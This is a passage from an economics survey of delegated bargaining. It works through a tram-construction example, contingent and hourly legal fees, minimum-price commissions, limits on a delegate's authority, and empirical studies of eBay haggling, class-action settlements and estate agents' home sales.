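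The delegate's share of the cost also has to match his share of the payment. If he receives a fraction β of the payment and bears a fraction s of the cost c, he accepts a payment x only if it is at least (s/β)c. On soft ground, where the cost is 60, a delegate who receives 5 per cent of the payment will sign for 36 if he bears 3 per cent of the cost, but will demand 120 if he bears 10 per cent.

Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001), in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients*, apply this principle in proposing that a lawyer bear the same fraction of the cost of a case as he receives of the award. A lawyer paid by the hour may reject a good settlement because a trial means more paid work. Under an ordinary contingent fee, he receives perhaps a quarter of the award but bears all of the cost, so he is inclined to work too little and settle too soon. Calandrillo (2024) likewise argues that contingent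 fees lead lawyers to settle cases that their clients should take to trial, and calls for a hybrid fee.

In their example, a win brings $60,000. The lawyer can work 30 hours, for a 40 per cent chance of winning, or 60 hours, for a 70 per cent chance, and his time is worth $200 an hour. A client who understood this would want 60 hours, which gives the case a net expected value of $30,000. On an ordinary 25 per cent fee, a lawyer who works 60 hours loses $1,500 on average, so he works 30 and just breaks even. A trial is then worth nothing to him, so he would rather take any settlement, however small. If somebody else pays for three quarters of his time, a trial with 60 hours of work is worth $7,500 to him. He would earn the same from his fee on a $30,000 settlement, so he turns down anything lower, as the client would wish.

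Clients usually cannot afford to pay for losing cases, so a third party would reimburse the lawyer in return for an upfront fee. In the example, the lawyer and the third party both break even if the lawyer's share is about 28.6 per cent, and the client keeps the full $30,000.

Polinsky and Rubinfeld's scheme requires a record of the lawyer's hours, and the third party can pay for each hour as the lawyer works it. The tram firm has no equivalent record when its manager signs, because it learns its cost only by building the line. It can't pay a profit share until the accounts are ready, and by then the manager may have left.

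### Checking the cost afterwards

An audit could work without a share of the cost if the manager had to repay money after a bad contract. With the bonus of 2, he signs for as little as 40 on soft ground. Suppose he must repay a fixed sum if the line costs more than the city paid. If construction takes a year, a repayment at the end is worth only 28 per cent of its face value to him when he signs, so it must exceed 3.5, well above the bonus, to stop him from signing just below 60. If there is an even chance that he will have left by then, it must exceed 7.

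Such a rule penalizes the manager for signing a bad contract but not for refusing a good one, because a deal he turns down produces no accounts to audit. If the survey predicts the cost only to within 10, he will hesitate to sign for less than 70 on soft ground, although 60 would cover the cost on average. An audit meant to prevent poor deals can therefore make the talks longer.

The director could also use the audit to discourage stalling by requiring the manager to repay his fees, with interest, if the ground proves firm. A low-cost manager who pretended to have a high cost would then earn nothing extra while he waited, so the credible wait would fall from 6.6 rounds back to 3.85. A high-cost manager would keep his fees. But the rule would not apply to a manager who never signs.

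### Commission above a minimum price

A seller who knows her own cost has more options. One example is the car dealer in Cai and Cont's model, whose cost is set at zero and whose delegate learns what the buyer would pay only when the two meet. Effort improves the delegate's bargaining position. An abler delegate finds effort less burdensome, and only the delegate knows how able he is.

If the contract does not affect how the buyer bargains, the best arrangement is a menu of fixed payments and commissions. An able delegate chooses a high commission and a low fixed payment because he expects to earn more from his effort. The ablest keeps all the revenue and may pay the seller for the job, much as a franchisee does. The fixed payment does not affect the bargaining, because the seller pays or receives it beforehand.

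The seller can do better if the buyer sees the contract and believes that it will not change. She then pays commission only on the part of the price above a minimum z, and charges the delegate for any shortfall. If the buyer values the good at s and the delegate can obtain a fraction r of whatever is left to divide, the price is

z + r(s − z).

Suppose the delegate obtains a third of the difference between the buyer's value and the minimum price. If the buyer's value is 800, a minimum of 380 raises the price from 267 to 520, but buyers with values below 380 no longer buy. Raising the minimum z by 1 adds 1 − r to the price of each remaining sale, where r is the delegate's share of the difference, but loses the whole price z from each buyer it drives away. The best minimum balances the gain against the loss.

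In Cai and Cont's numerical example, buyers' values are spread evenly between 10 and 950. The ranges run from the least able delegate to the most able.

| | No minimum price | With a minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum price | none | 390 to 365 |
| Commission | 83% to 100% of the price | 52% to 100% of the part above the minimum |
| Buyers who leave without a deal | none | 39% |
| Seller's expected gain | 170 | 281 |
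| Buyer's expected gain | 256 | 115 |
| Gains lost because no deal is made | none | 76 |

Less able delegates get less discretion and weaker incentives. An able delegate is cheaper to motivate, so the seller relies more on his effort and can lower the minimum price she sets for him, which saves some sales that would otherwise be lost. She relies more on the minimum when the delegate is less able. In this example, the difference in discretion is only 25 on a scale that runs to 950. In the 2004 published version, Cai and Cont describe incentives and commitment as substitutes.

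That relation disappears if effort helps the delegate find a buyer instead of improving his position against one. In their example of this case, every delegate gets the same minimum price of about 317, and a third of the meetings end without a deal. The commission is between 225 and 300 per cent of the part of the price above the minimum, so the seller would lose money on each extra unit of price if the delegate did not pay her in advance. Their formula implies that a delegate of middling ability pays her about 88 in advance.

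None of this slows the bargaining, because the delegate and the buyer know each other's positions. The seller accepts the breakdowns in return for better terms from the buyers who remain.

She can choose a sensible minimum because she knows her own cost, whereas the tram director doesn't know the firm's. Suppose the line might be worth only 50 to the city, and the manager and the city would evenly split any surplus above the minimum. If the director set the minimum at 20, the manager would sign for 35, and the firm would lose 25 if the ground were soft. If the director set it at 60, there would be no deal, and the two sides would forgo a gain of 30 if the ground were firm.

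If everyone knows that the line is worth 100, as in the original case, the director hardly needs the survey. She could use what Cai and Cont call a target contract, refusing to pay the manager for any price below 99. The city would then have to pay 99, and the firm would gain 79 or 39, depending on its cost. But the city might offer 70 and wait. The director knows that 70 covers the cost in either case, so she would be tempted to relax the target, and the city would have reason to expect that.

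Cai and Cont recognise that when a buyer's value is just below the minimum, both sides gain if the seller lowers it, and a buyer who expects her to do so will not take the minimum seriously. They suggest that a seller who makes many similar sales, or employs several delegates, can keep to the minimum to protect her reputation. In car dealerships, salespeople typically earn 25 to 30 per cent of the profit above the invoice price. That price can serve as a minimum because it overstates what the car costs the dealer, who later gets part of it back from the manufacturer. A firm that builds one tram line for a city has less of a reputation to protect. When they wrote, Cai and Cont knew of no empirical study showing that principals use delegates strategically in this way.

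### Letting the delegate choose his contract

A menu of contracts can reveal the tram firm's cost, rather than the manager's ability, only if his pay depends on that cost. Otherwise he would rank the contracts the same way whatever the survey showed. A profit share makes his pay depend on the cost. Suppose rounds are short, so that the city pays about 60, and the director offers him either a 5 per cent share or a flat sum of 1. He takes the share on firm ground, where it is worth 2, and the flat sum on soft ground, where the share is worth nothing. The director learns the cost from his choice, and if it is high she can set 60 as the minimum price.

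Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, study an uninformed principal who can pay an informed agent but has only limited power to commit herself. She could pay enough to align his interests with hers in every circumstance and leave the decision to him, but this is never the best contract. The best one aligns their interests fully in some circumstances and not at all in others. Foerster and Habermacher (2025) also let the agent pay the principal, so an agent who values the right to decide can compensate her for it. The principal then delegates whenever doing so gives the two of them more in total. These results involve only a principal and an agent, with no opponent watching.

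In the tram case, the menu would not work if the city could see it. If the manager chose the share, the city would conclude that the cost was 20 and offer no more than that. The share would then be worth nothing to him, so he would take the flat sum on firm ground too, and the director would learn nothing from his choice.

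## Limiting the delegate's authority and asking it for the limit

The director can change what her manager is allowed to do instead of what he earns. She can promise to leave the talks to him, forbid him to sign below a certain price, or ask him for the survey result and negotiate herself. These measures work by changing what the city expects after a refusal, so they help only if the city believes in them.

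### A promise to stay out of the talks

In Kosterina's model, the director decides each round whether to send her manager. If she could commit to sending him every round, the city would face only an informed bargainer and would immediately offer the highest possible cost, as it does when there is no director. In the example where the manager's cost lies between 0 and 0.8 and the firm's cost averages 0.478, the firm would then gain 0.8 − 0.478 = 0.322 on average, whereas it gains nothing if the director always bargains in person.

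In that example, the firm might get 0.8 even without a promise. The promise only rules out the equilibria with lower prices. It matters more when the firm's cost is always 0.1 above the manager's, because without a promise the director signs at 0.5 and the firm gains nothing. With the promise, the city offers 0.8 and the firm gains 0.3 on average.

In return, the director has to accept some contracts that lose money. The manager signs for 0.8 even when the job costs the firm between 0.8 and 0.9, which happens one time in eight. If earlier refusals had ruled out all the other cases, the director would want to overrule the manager, and the city pays 0.8 only because it knows she can't.

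A large enough penalty for taking over would work as well as an absolute promise. The manager never signs for less than his own cost, so no contract he signs can lose the firm more than 0.1. If taking over cost the director more than 0.1, she would never do it, and the city would know this. But she must owe the penalty as soon as she starts negotiating with the city. If she owed it only on signing, she would refuse any offer that did not cover it, so the city would have to pay it and taking over would again cost her nothing.

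Kosterina suggests that less turnover in government, or longer terms for company directors, would make such promises easier to keep. Longer terms protect the manager from a new director with other plans, but not from the current director changing her mind, so a penalty seems safer.

The promise is valuable only because the city makes all the offers. If the firm made them, the director could ask for the project's whole value of 1 without knowing the cost, and she would gain nothing by sending the manager.

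A promise not to take over can cause more delay than no promise if the city doubts it. In Kosterina's immediate-agreement equilibria, a director who is free to take over gets a poor price but reaches agreement at once. If the city expects the promise to fail at some random date, it has a reason to wait for that date. In the earlier example, even a 1 per cent chance of a takeover each month led to an average delay of 33 months.

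### Asking for the cost

The director could also ask the manager what the job will cost and then bargain in person. In an equilibrium Kosterina describes, the director announces that she will go herself whatever he reports. The manager then gets nothing, so he has no reason to lie and tells her the truth. The city now faces a director who knows her cost, and it quickly offers a price equal to the highest cost the firm can have, which is 0.9 when the firm's cost is always 0.1 above the manager's. The firm gains 0.4 on average, more than under the promise, and never signs a contract that loses money.

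The city must know that the director has received a report, but it must not learn the report's contents. If it knew them, it would offer exactly the firm's cost, and the firm would gain nothing.

The manager has no reason to tell the truth either, which is the weak point. Kosterina therefore adds the assumption that reporting takes a little effort, such as the time to prepare an answer, while staying silent takes none. A manager who will be bypassed anyway then says nothing, so he reports only if he gains something by it, such as being sent to the talks.

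Suppose a report costs the manager 0.02 and the director sends him only if he makes one. If managers with costs up to 0.8 reported, the city would offer them at most 0.8. A manager with a cost of 0.79 would gain at most 0.01 from that offer, less than the report costs him, so he would stay silent, as would everyone else with a cost above 0.78. But then the city need not offer more than 0.78, so managers with costs above 0.76 would stay silent too. The process continues until nobody reports. A smaller reporting cost makes the steps smaller, but Kosterina proves that any positive cost, however small, rules out informative reporting.

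She concludes that presidents and diplomats, or directors and division managers, should exchange little important information during negotiations. Embassies nevertheless report home constantly, most likely because an employer can, in practice, discipline a delegate who refuses to answer. If the manager stood to lose more by staying silent than by reporting, the unravelling would not start. But a duty to report does not make him honest, and the director would still need a way to check what he says, such as reading the survey herself.

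Giving the manager a small stake in deals that the director signs has mixed effects. Let α be his stake, so that he gets α(y − c) if she signs for y, where c is his own cost. He then accepts an offer x only if

x − c ≥ α(y − c).

In the example with the average cost of 0.478, suppose the city offers the manager 0.5 and the director takes over if he refuses. With no stake, every manager with a cost up to 0.5 accepts. With a stake of 0.1, managers with costs above about 0.484 refuse, because the director will get about 0.64 and they will share in it. The stake means they lose a little less by being bypassed. Kosterina finds that such a stake makes higher opening offers possible.

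A stake also destroys the equilibrium with honest reports. A manager with a stake wants the director to settle as she would if the firm's cost were equal to his own, so he shades his report in that direction. The benefit of lying is small when rounds are short, but he was honest only because he was indifferent, so even a small benefit is enough to make him lie. But a stake also gives him a reason to want her informed. If the city knows she has a report, the price in the other example rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and a tenth of that increase is 0.04, twice the cost of reporting. Rough but useful reports might therefore survive when the manager has both a stake and a reporting cost, a combination that Kosterina does not analyse.

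### Price floors and deadlines

In the original tram case, if the director forbids her manager to sign for less than 60, she doesn't have to rely on his honesty or the survey. With monthly rounds, the city would otherwise offer 52.4, then 56, then 60. With this floor, it has no reason to make the first two offers, so the two sides agree at once. The firm's expected gain rises from 25.9 to 32, the city's falls from 43.0 to 40, and the loss of 3.12 from delay disappears.

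A higher floor would bring in more. Kosterina notes that if the director could commit in each round to which offers she will allow, she would allow only an offer of the project's whole value. This is equivalent to letting her make the offers. When the firm's cost is always 0.1 above the manager's, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Price | Firm's average gain | City's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
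| Director free to take over | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Binding promise never to take over | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Honest private report to the director | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Floor equal to the whole value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Agreement is immediate in every row, so the choice of arrangement affects only the price. The arrangements that pay the firm the most are also the least credible.

A deadline meant to speed up talks can help the city rather than the firm. Suppose rounds are short and the manager's authority ends after three months. The city can make useless offers until the last day and then offer slightly more than 20. A manager with low costs will accept, because no better offer can follow. The city expects 0.8 × 80 = 64 at the deadline, worth 46.7 at the start, compared with about 40 without a deadline. The firm gets almost nothing if the ground is firm and loses the contract if it is soft. The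 city does better by waiting for the deadline than by paying 60 at once, unless the deadline is more than about four and a half months away.

The director would also be tempted to extend the deadline, because if it passed without a deal, the ground would be soft and the two sides could still share a gain of 40. If the city expects an extension, the deadline has no effect. A firm deadline would help her if her own side made the last offer.

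### When the opponent has a secret too

A floor of 60 is safe only because everybody knows the line is worth 100 to the city. Thereze and Vaidya study restrictions on a delegate when the opponent may also have a secret. In their model, the principal never meets the opponent but draws up a list of menus, each containing one or more contracts. Unlike Kosterina's manager, the delegate makes the offer. The delegate, who knows d, picks a menu from the list and shows it to the opponent, who knows s and picks a contract from it. Either the delegate or the opponent can walk away.

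Let Y(d, s) be the contract that results when the delegate knows d and the opponent knows s, and let o stand for no deal. The payoffs are u_D for the delegate and u_O for the opponent. Theorem 1 states that the principal can bring about the rule Y with some list of menus exactly when two conditions hold. For every d and every d′ that the delegate might pretend to know,

E[u_D(Y(d, s), d)] ≥ E[u_D(Y(d′, s), d)] and E[u_D(Y(d, s), d)] ≥ u_D(o, d),

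where E is the average over s, given d. For every d, s and s′,

u_O(Y(d, s), s) ≥ u_O(Y(d, s′), s) and u_O(Y(d, s), s) ≥ u_O(o, s).

The delegate has to expect, before he learns what the opponent knows, that taking part and acting on his true information will be worthwhile on average. The opponent has to be willing to do the same whatever the delegate knows.

The opponent sees the menu before he chooses, and the delegate's information affects him only through that menu. He takes the contract he likes best, so he can't prefer one meant for an opponent with different information, and he can always leave. Both must hold for every menu the delegate might show him, which gives the second condition. Conversely, if a rule meets both conditions, the principal can write one menu for each d, containing the contracts Y(d, s) for every s. The opponent picks the contract meant for him, and a delegate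 who picks the wrong menu does no better than one who misreports d.

A mediator who spoke to both sides privately could do more than a delegate, because the opponent would have to decide before learning what the delegate knew. The mediator could then offer the opponent a plan in which he loses in some cases and gains in others. If a delegate offered the same plan, the opponent would recognize the cases in which he loses and refuse. This difference arises because delegates are limited to offering menus. If a delegate could also run a procedure that hid its own information until the end, the principal would lose nothing by delegating.

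### A cap on a generous agency

Thereze and Vaidya apply the theorem to an agency that knows how useful a purchase is but tends to overspend its ministry's money. A purchase of q units for a payment t gives the agency bq − t and the ministry v(b)q − t, where v(b) ≤ b. The gap between b and v(b) never shrinks as b rises. Under a standard condition on the distribution of b, the ministry should let the agency buy as it pleases if b is at or below a cap. An agency with a higher b must act as if its b equaled the cap.

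Suppose the agency wants one repair job done, and b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The job is worth 0.8b to the ministry. The contractor's cost, which only he knows, is also equally likely to be anything in that range. Without a limit, the agency offers half of b, while the ministry would prefer it to offer 0.4b. The paper's formulas put the cap at b = 66.7, so the agency may never offer more than 33.3. At that cap, b equals the job's average value to the ministry across all higher values of b.

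The cap raises the ministry's expected gain only from 5 to about 5.2, because it prevents some good purchases as well as overpayment. When b is 100, the agency would offer 50 without the cap and the ministry would prefer 40, but the cap allows only 33.3. A contractor with a cost of 38 then turns the job down, although it is worth 80 to the ministry.

The ministry could equally limit the agency's expected spending, in this example to 11.1 per job, counting the jobs that contractors refuse. When purchases vary in size, setting a maximum price for each quantity may be easier. Thereze and Vaidya show that these price limits work just as well if suppliers' costs rise in a regular way with quantity and high-cost suppliers are at least as common as low-cost ones. Otherwise, an agency might drop some options from its menu to push suppliers into delivering more than the ministry wants.

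### A workshop with two owners

The drawback of using a delegate is clearest when the delegate owns part of what is at stake. Suppose two partners each own half of a workshop. Each privately knows what the whole workshop is worth to him, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A court wants the workshop to go to the partner who values it more, but the court will not add any money. One partner, acting as the delegate, makes the offer under rules that the court sets.

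If the delegate values the workshop at 60, the rules must have him offer the other partner a choice between selling her half for 42 and buying the delegate's half for 18. The other partner does better by buying when her value minus 18 exceeds 42, so she buys exactly when she values the workshop at more than 60. The delegate ends up with 18 in both cases, because he either gets the whole workshop, worth 60 to him, and pays 42, or sells his half for 18. His half is worth 30 to him, so he will not take part.

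The court can't simply raise the price the delegate gets. He would misreport his value unless his payoff rose with his true value at a fixed rate, so any increase would have to go to every delegate, whatever his value. But if the workshop is worth nothing to either partner, there is no gain to pay the increase from, and the other partner would refuse to take part.

A mediator does not have this problem, because the other partner agrees to the procedure without knowing the delegate's value. In this example, a mediator could arrange the division so that a partner with a value of 60 expects 34.7, more than the 30 his half is worth to him. Averaged over all values, each partner would gain 8.3, half of the 16.7 gained by giving the workshop to the partner who values it more. Cramton and colleagues proved in 1987 that mediated division can be efficient when the shares are similar enough. Thereze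 and Vaidya show that division through a delegate is never efficient, whatever the shares and the distribution of values. If the principal owns the whole asset instead, delegation does not reduce efficiency.

Some partnership agreements contain a "Texas shootout" clause, under which one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. This is also inefficient. In the example, a partner with a value of 60 would make an offer that prices the whole workshop at 55, so a partner with a value of 57 would buy it from him.

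To get the efficient result through a delegate, the court would have to add about 4.2 on average, a quarter of the gain from moving the workshop to the right owner. The amount depends on who makes the offer. Suppose one partner's value could be anything from 0 to 100 and everybody knows that the other's is very close to 50. The court would need to add almost nothing if the partner with the value near 50 made the offer, and about 12.5 if the other partner did. The paper's proposition on this appears to name the wrong partner, but its proof and explanation support letting the partner whose value is less uncertain make the offer.

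Restrictions can also work without any loss to the principal. In the paper's last application, a seller reaches buyers through a dealer who could keep the good for himself. If every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely for both dealer and buyer, an unrestricted dealer who values the good at 60 would resell it for 80. The seller can get him to charge 60 by tying the wholesale price to the resale price. She also takes back unsold goods for 50 so that dealers with low values take part. She earns as much as if she had auctioned the good directly to the dealer and the buyer.

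All of these results concern a single round, in which the delegate shows one menu and the opponent picks from it or leaves. Deals can therefore be missed or distorted, but not delayed. If the agency could return with a better offer, contractors would have a reason to hold out for it, and a cap would also limit what they could gain by waiting.

*Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (Yamaguchi, 2025) studies the opposite extreme from these delegates, a go-between who cannot bind anybody. She proposes a price that takes effect only if both seller and buyer accept it, and she favours high prices because she earns a commission. If the commission is small enough, she can still raise the expected joint gain above what is possible when the seller proposes the price. Unlike the tram manager, who is useful because of what he knows, she helps because she doesn't know the seller's value and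 so may propose prices that the seller never would.

### Giving the other side a menu

The uninformed side can also offer a menu to an informed opponent. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) analyses a proposer, such as a legislature, that needs the approval of a veto player, such as a president. They bargain over policy, and neither side pays the other. The proposer does not know which policy the veto player likes best, and a veto preserves the status quo.

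Suppose one country wants another to cut its fishing by 100 tonnes. The second country's delegate knows his country's ideal cut, which lies between 0 and 100, and he vetoes any proposal that is further from the ideal than no cut at all. A take-it-or-leave-it demand for 100 succeeds only if the ideal is above 50. The first country could instead let the delegate choose any cut up to 100.

If the probability of an ideal falls steadily as the ideal gets larger, reaching zero at 100, free choice produces an average cut of 33 tonnes and the single demand produces 25. If the probability rises steadily instead, free choice produces 67 and the demand 75. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that free choice is best for the proposer when higher ideals are less likely throughout this range. If higher ideals are more likely and the proposer cares only about the average policy, the single demand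 is best. In intermediate cases, the best menu often has a minimum, such as any cut from 40 to 100.

A proposer should therefore give an opponent less choice when their aims are more likely to agree, because a veto is then less of a danger. A principal is usually advised to give her own expert more freedom in that case, because an expert who shares her aims will use it for her benefit. The rules for designing a menu to offer to an opponent should therefore not be used to draft a negotiator's mandate.

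A menu avoids delay because the informed side can immediately choose the option that suits it, without having to prove anything by waiting. But this works only if the proposer offers the same menu after a veto. If the delegate expected a better menu next month, he would have a reason to veto this one.

### Tied hands

Schelling's argument for delegates also depends on the delegate standing firm. An opponent will press a negotiator who is free to give way. If the negotiator truly cannot, the opponent must choose between his terms and no deal. Once the opponent has refused those terms, however, both the principal and her delegate would like to change the delegate's instructions. If they could do so instantly and at no cost, the opponent would ignore the instructions.

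Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated bargaining and renegotiation*, study a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate his own contract. They find that delegation keeps some of its advantage because renegotiation takes time, and that it always benefits the seller if the players are patient enough.

The tram case shows how time can protect a floor. Suppose rounds are short, so that without a floor the city would pay 60 at once and keep 40. The director sets a higher floor, but if the city refuses to pay it, she asks her board to lift it, which takes m months. The city would rather pay a floor z now than wait if

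100 − z ≥ 0.9^m × 40.

| Months needed to lift the floor | Highest floor that the city pays at once | Firm's average gain at that floor | Firm's average gain if the floor is any higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 36.0 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 70.8 | 42.8 | 23.3 |
| 6 | 78.7 | 50.7 | 17.0 |
| 12 | 88.7 | 60.7 | 9.0 |

Without a floor, the firm would gain 32 on average. If the board needs three months, a floor of 70 brings in more than that on the first day. A floor of 72, though meant to stop the city from haggling, makes it wait three months and then pay 60, which leaves the firm with less than it would have had without a floor. A slower board increases both the gain from a well-chosen floor and the loss from one that is slightly too high. A director who is unsure how patient the city is should therefore set the floor well below the figure in the table.

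She could avoid the waiting by making the floor impossible to lift, but then she would lose the contract if the line were worth less to the city than the floor. When the floor can be lifted, some negotiations that would have broken down end in a delayed agreement instead.

The gains from delegation also depend on the seller's alternatives. In an extension of the model in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, the parties search for trading partners in a market, and delegation brings smaller gains when search is more efficient.

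Price limits become more dangerous when both sides use them. Suppose everyone knows the ground is firm, so the cost is 20. The firm has forbidden its manager to sign below 80, and the city council has forbidden its negotiator to pay more than 60. Either side can remove its limit at any time, but each hopes the other will do so first.

In one equilibrium, both sides give way at random times. The firm gains 40 by giving way now and 60 if the city does, so it is willing to wait only if the city gives way at twice the rate at which the deal loses value. The city gains 20 by giving way and 40 if the firm does, so the firm must give way at exactly the rate at which the deal loses value. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, the talks last a little over three months on average. The firm expects 40 and the city 20, the same as each would get by giving way on the first day. Delay wastes the other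 20 of the joint gain of 80.

In other equilibria, one side concedes immediately because everyone expects it to. A floor can therefore work well against an unconstrained opponent but still cause months of delay against one that is also constrained.

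## Evidence from lawyers, estate agents and experiments

The case for particular pay rules and limits on authority has so far rested on calculation. Economists and legal scholars have also studied real delegates, including lawyers under different fees, estate agents who sell their own houses as well as clients', and laboratory subjects who bargain for somebody else. These studies suggest that a delegate's pay, skill and selection affect whether and when the two sides agree, but none isolates the case in which only the delegate knows the principal's reservation value.

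### Slow bargaining without a delegate

Slow talks do not prove that a delegate is at fault, because people who bargain for themselves are often slow too. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* studies negotiations over more than 25 million listings on eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers exchange offers and counteroffers. Only a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. The rest ended in a later agreement or none, though in some of them no price may have suited both sides.

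*The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong and Waisman, 2025) used the same data to measure how one side's delay affects the other side's response. Sellers took an average of 5.4 hours to make a counteroffer and buyers took 6.1, while offers stay valid for 48 hours. A seller may be slow to answer because her item is unusual or the buyer's offer is poor, so directly comparing fast and slow traders would be misleading. Fong and Waisman instead predicted each trader's speed from how long the same person had taken in an earlier negotiation over a different item with a different opponent. Someone who has spent little time online lately will probably be slow again, for reasons unrelated to the current deal.

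The table gives the estimated effect of doubling one side's average delay, in percentage points.

| Response of the other side | Seller takes twice as long | Buyer takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| Makes a counteroffer | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Declines | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Haggling is shorter when either side waits longer to respond, but buyers tend to walk away from a slow seller, while sellers tend to give in to a slow buyer. Doubling the seller's delay lowers the chance of a sale by 1.3 percentage points, from about 30 per cent, and raises the final price by $0.74 relative to the buyer's first offer. Based on these averages, the higher price is worth roughly $0.21 per negotiation to the seller. This makes up for the lost sales only if selling to this buyer is worth less than about $16 more to her than keeping the item for somebody else.

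These results are consistent with signalling by waiting. Traders whose offers suggested that they had less to gain waited longer, as in Cramton's model. Fong and Waisman cannot tell whether anybody waits on purpose, or whether opponents read a slow answer as a sign of a tight limit or of patience. Another weakness of the method is that habitually slow sellers may put buyers off in other ways, such as describing their goods badly. The study concerns bargaining in which each side has a secret, and it does not compare delegates with people bargaining for themselves.

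Delegates did take part in an older market that Fong and Waisman describe. Ambrus and colleagues (2018) studied thousands of captives whom Barbary pirates held in Algiers and released for ransom between 1575 and 1692. Bargaining teams travelled to Algiers to negotiate. The study used the distances between the captives' home towns, the teams' home cities and the ports to isolate the effect of delay, and found that longer delay lowered the ransom. The data include only captives who were eventually freed, so they cannot show how often holding out failed. The study also compares quick ransoms with slow ones, rather than teams with families who bargained for themselves.

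### Lawyers who earn more by waiting

According to *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, the dominant view is that lawyers prolong and escalate disputes in ways that enrich the profession but not its clients. If so, hourly fees should lengthen disputes more than contingency fees, which give the lawyer only a share of the proceeds.

Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, used two data sets to test how lawyers' fees affect the quality of claims and the time to settlement. They compared states in 1992 using a difference-in-differences test, which compares gaps between groups of cases so that lasting differences between the groups cancel out. They also followed medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after a law limited contingency fees, which gave lawyers a reason to charge by the hour instead. They concluded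 that hourly fees encourage weak claims and delay settlement.

The conclusion about weak claims makes the conclusion about time harder to interpret. A lawyer who earns nothing from a lost case has a reason to turn weak cases away that a lawyer who bills by the hour lacks. If weak cases take longer to settle, the average time to settle could rise after a fee limit even if no lawyer stalled. The Florida comparison would also reflect any other change in the state's courts or insurance market at about the same time.

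Helland and Klick (2006), in *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, studied when class actions settle. In a class action, one lawyer sues on behalf of many people. Each class member usually has too little at stake to watch the lawyer, so a judge must approve both the settlement and the fee. Some courts tend to set the fee as a percentage of the settlement. Others use the "lodestar" method, which multiplies the hours the lawyer reports by the local hourly rate.

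A lawyer who is paid a percentage of the settlement isn't paid for the extra work of long talks. Helland and Klick base their prediction for this case on a 1992 model by Kathryn Spier, in which only the defendant knows how serious its wrongdoing was. The plaintiff concedes more early on, when settling saves more of the negotiating costs. The chance of settlement therefore falls as the talks go on, then jumps just before the trial because both sides want to avoid its cost.

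The lodestar method turns time into income, like the tram manager's fee for each round without a deal. But the lawyer gets nothing if he loses at trial. Let S be the fees he has earned during the talks, L the extra fees he would earn from a trial, and p his chance of winning. He prefers a trial only if

p(S + L) > S.

If a lawyer has worked 500 hours on the talks and expects to work another 100 on the trial at the same rate, his chance of winning must be above 83 per cent for a trial to be worth more to him than a settlement. His best plan is usually to keep talking until the trial is about to start and then settle. By then he will accept almost any settlement that the judge will approve, because his fee does not depend on the amount.

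Helland and Klick tested these predictions on all 408 class actions that ended between July 1992 and June 1994 in four federal court districts, in Pennsylvania, Florida, Illinois and California. The parties settled 154 of these cases before trial. Settlement talks lasted 896 days on average, and the 17 trials averaged 9.5 days. Helland and Klick estimated how likely an open case was to settle in each of ten periods, and whether an approaching trial date had a different effect in courts that relied more on the lodestar method. In those courts, cases were less likely to settle early, and settlement became more likely as the trial approached. In courts that generally awarded percentage fees, settlements came early and became less likely as the trial approached.

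This is the most direct evidence here of delegates who stall, but it depends on few courts and few trial dates. Courts had set a trial date in only about 17 per cent of the sample, and judges may choose the date partly in response to how the talks are going. Courts that favour the lodestar method could also have other habits that affect settlement times.

Helland and Klick also cite a finding by Eisenberg and Miller that fits poorly with their own. In a separate set of class actions from 1993 to 2002, the lodestar method made little difference to lawyers' fees. If lawyers delay settlements to bill more hours under this method, their fees should be higher. Judges may cut inflated bills, but then lawyers would have less reason to delay.

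Class members probably know little about the value of their claim, so their lawyer is in a similar position to the tram manager. However, the defendant's lawyers can also estimate the likely award, and in Spier's model the defendant holds the important private information. Helland and Klick compare methods of pay but have no comparison group of well-informed clients, so they cannot show whether members who knew what their claim was worth would have stopped the delay. They do cite evidence from another of their studies that busy judges check settlements less carefully and that lawyers' fees are then higher.

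*Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* analyses cases from 2004 to 2013, of which 84 per cent settled. The lawyers' fee was almost always a third of the client's net recovery, the legal maximum. Fees therefore varied too little for researchers to use these cases to test whether a different share would speed up settlements.

### Estate agents who sell too soon

Estate agents, by contrast, seem to sell their clients' houses too quickly. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared houses that agents sold for clients with the agents' own. After adjusting for observable differences, they found that the agents' own houses sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

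An ordinary commission would produce this result. Suppose a client's house would sell for 300,000 today, or for 3.7 per cent more after another week and a half of viewings. The agent keeps 1.5 per cent of the price, and the extra viewings cost him 300 in time and advertising. Waiting would raise the price by 11,100 but his income by only 166.50, so he advises the client to accept today's offer. The price would have to rise by 20,000 for his share to cover the 300. If he owned the house, he would keep the whole 11,100.

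A lawyer on a contingent fee may settle too soon for the same reason. Cai and Cont recommend a commission on the amount above a minimum price, which would make the estate agent more patient. For example, 30 per cent of everything above 285,000 would pay him the same 4,500 at today's price, but he would earn another 3,330 by waiting.

If agents stalled, their clients' houses would take longer to sell without fetching more. Levitt and Syverson found instead that agents' own houses took 9.5 days longer to sell than their clients' houses and fetched 3.7 per cent more. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, waiting 9.5 days costs an owner only about 0.26 per cent of the price, so a client should want the wait if it brings in the extra 3.7 per cent. An owner may also spend that time looking for a better buyer, which is not delay in the sense used here because the better agreement was not yet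 available.

The difference might have other causes. Agents may own houses that are better in ways the sales records do not show, or may prepare them more carefully for sale. They may also be under less pressure to move by a certain date.

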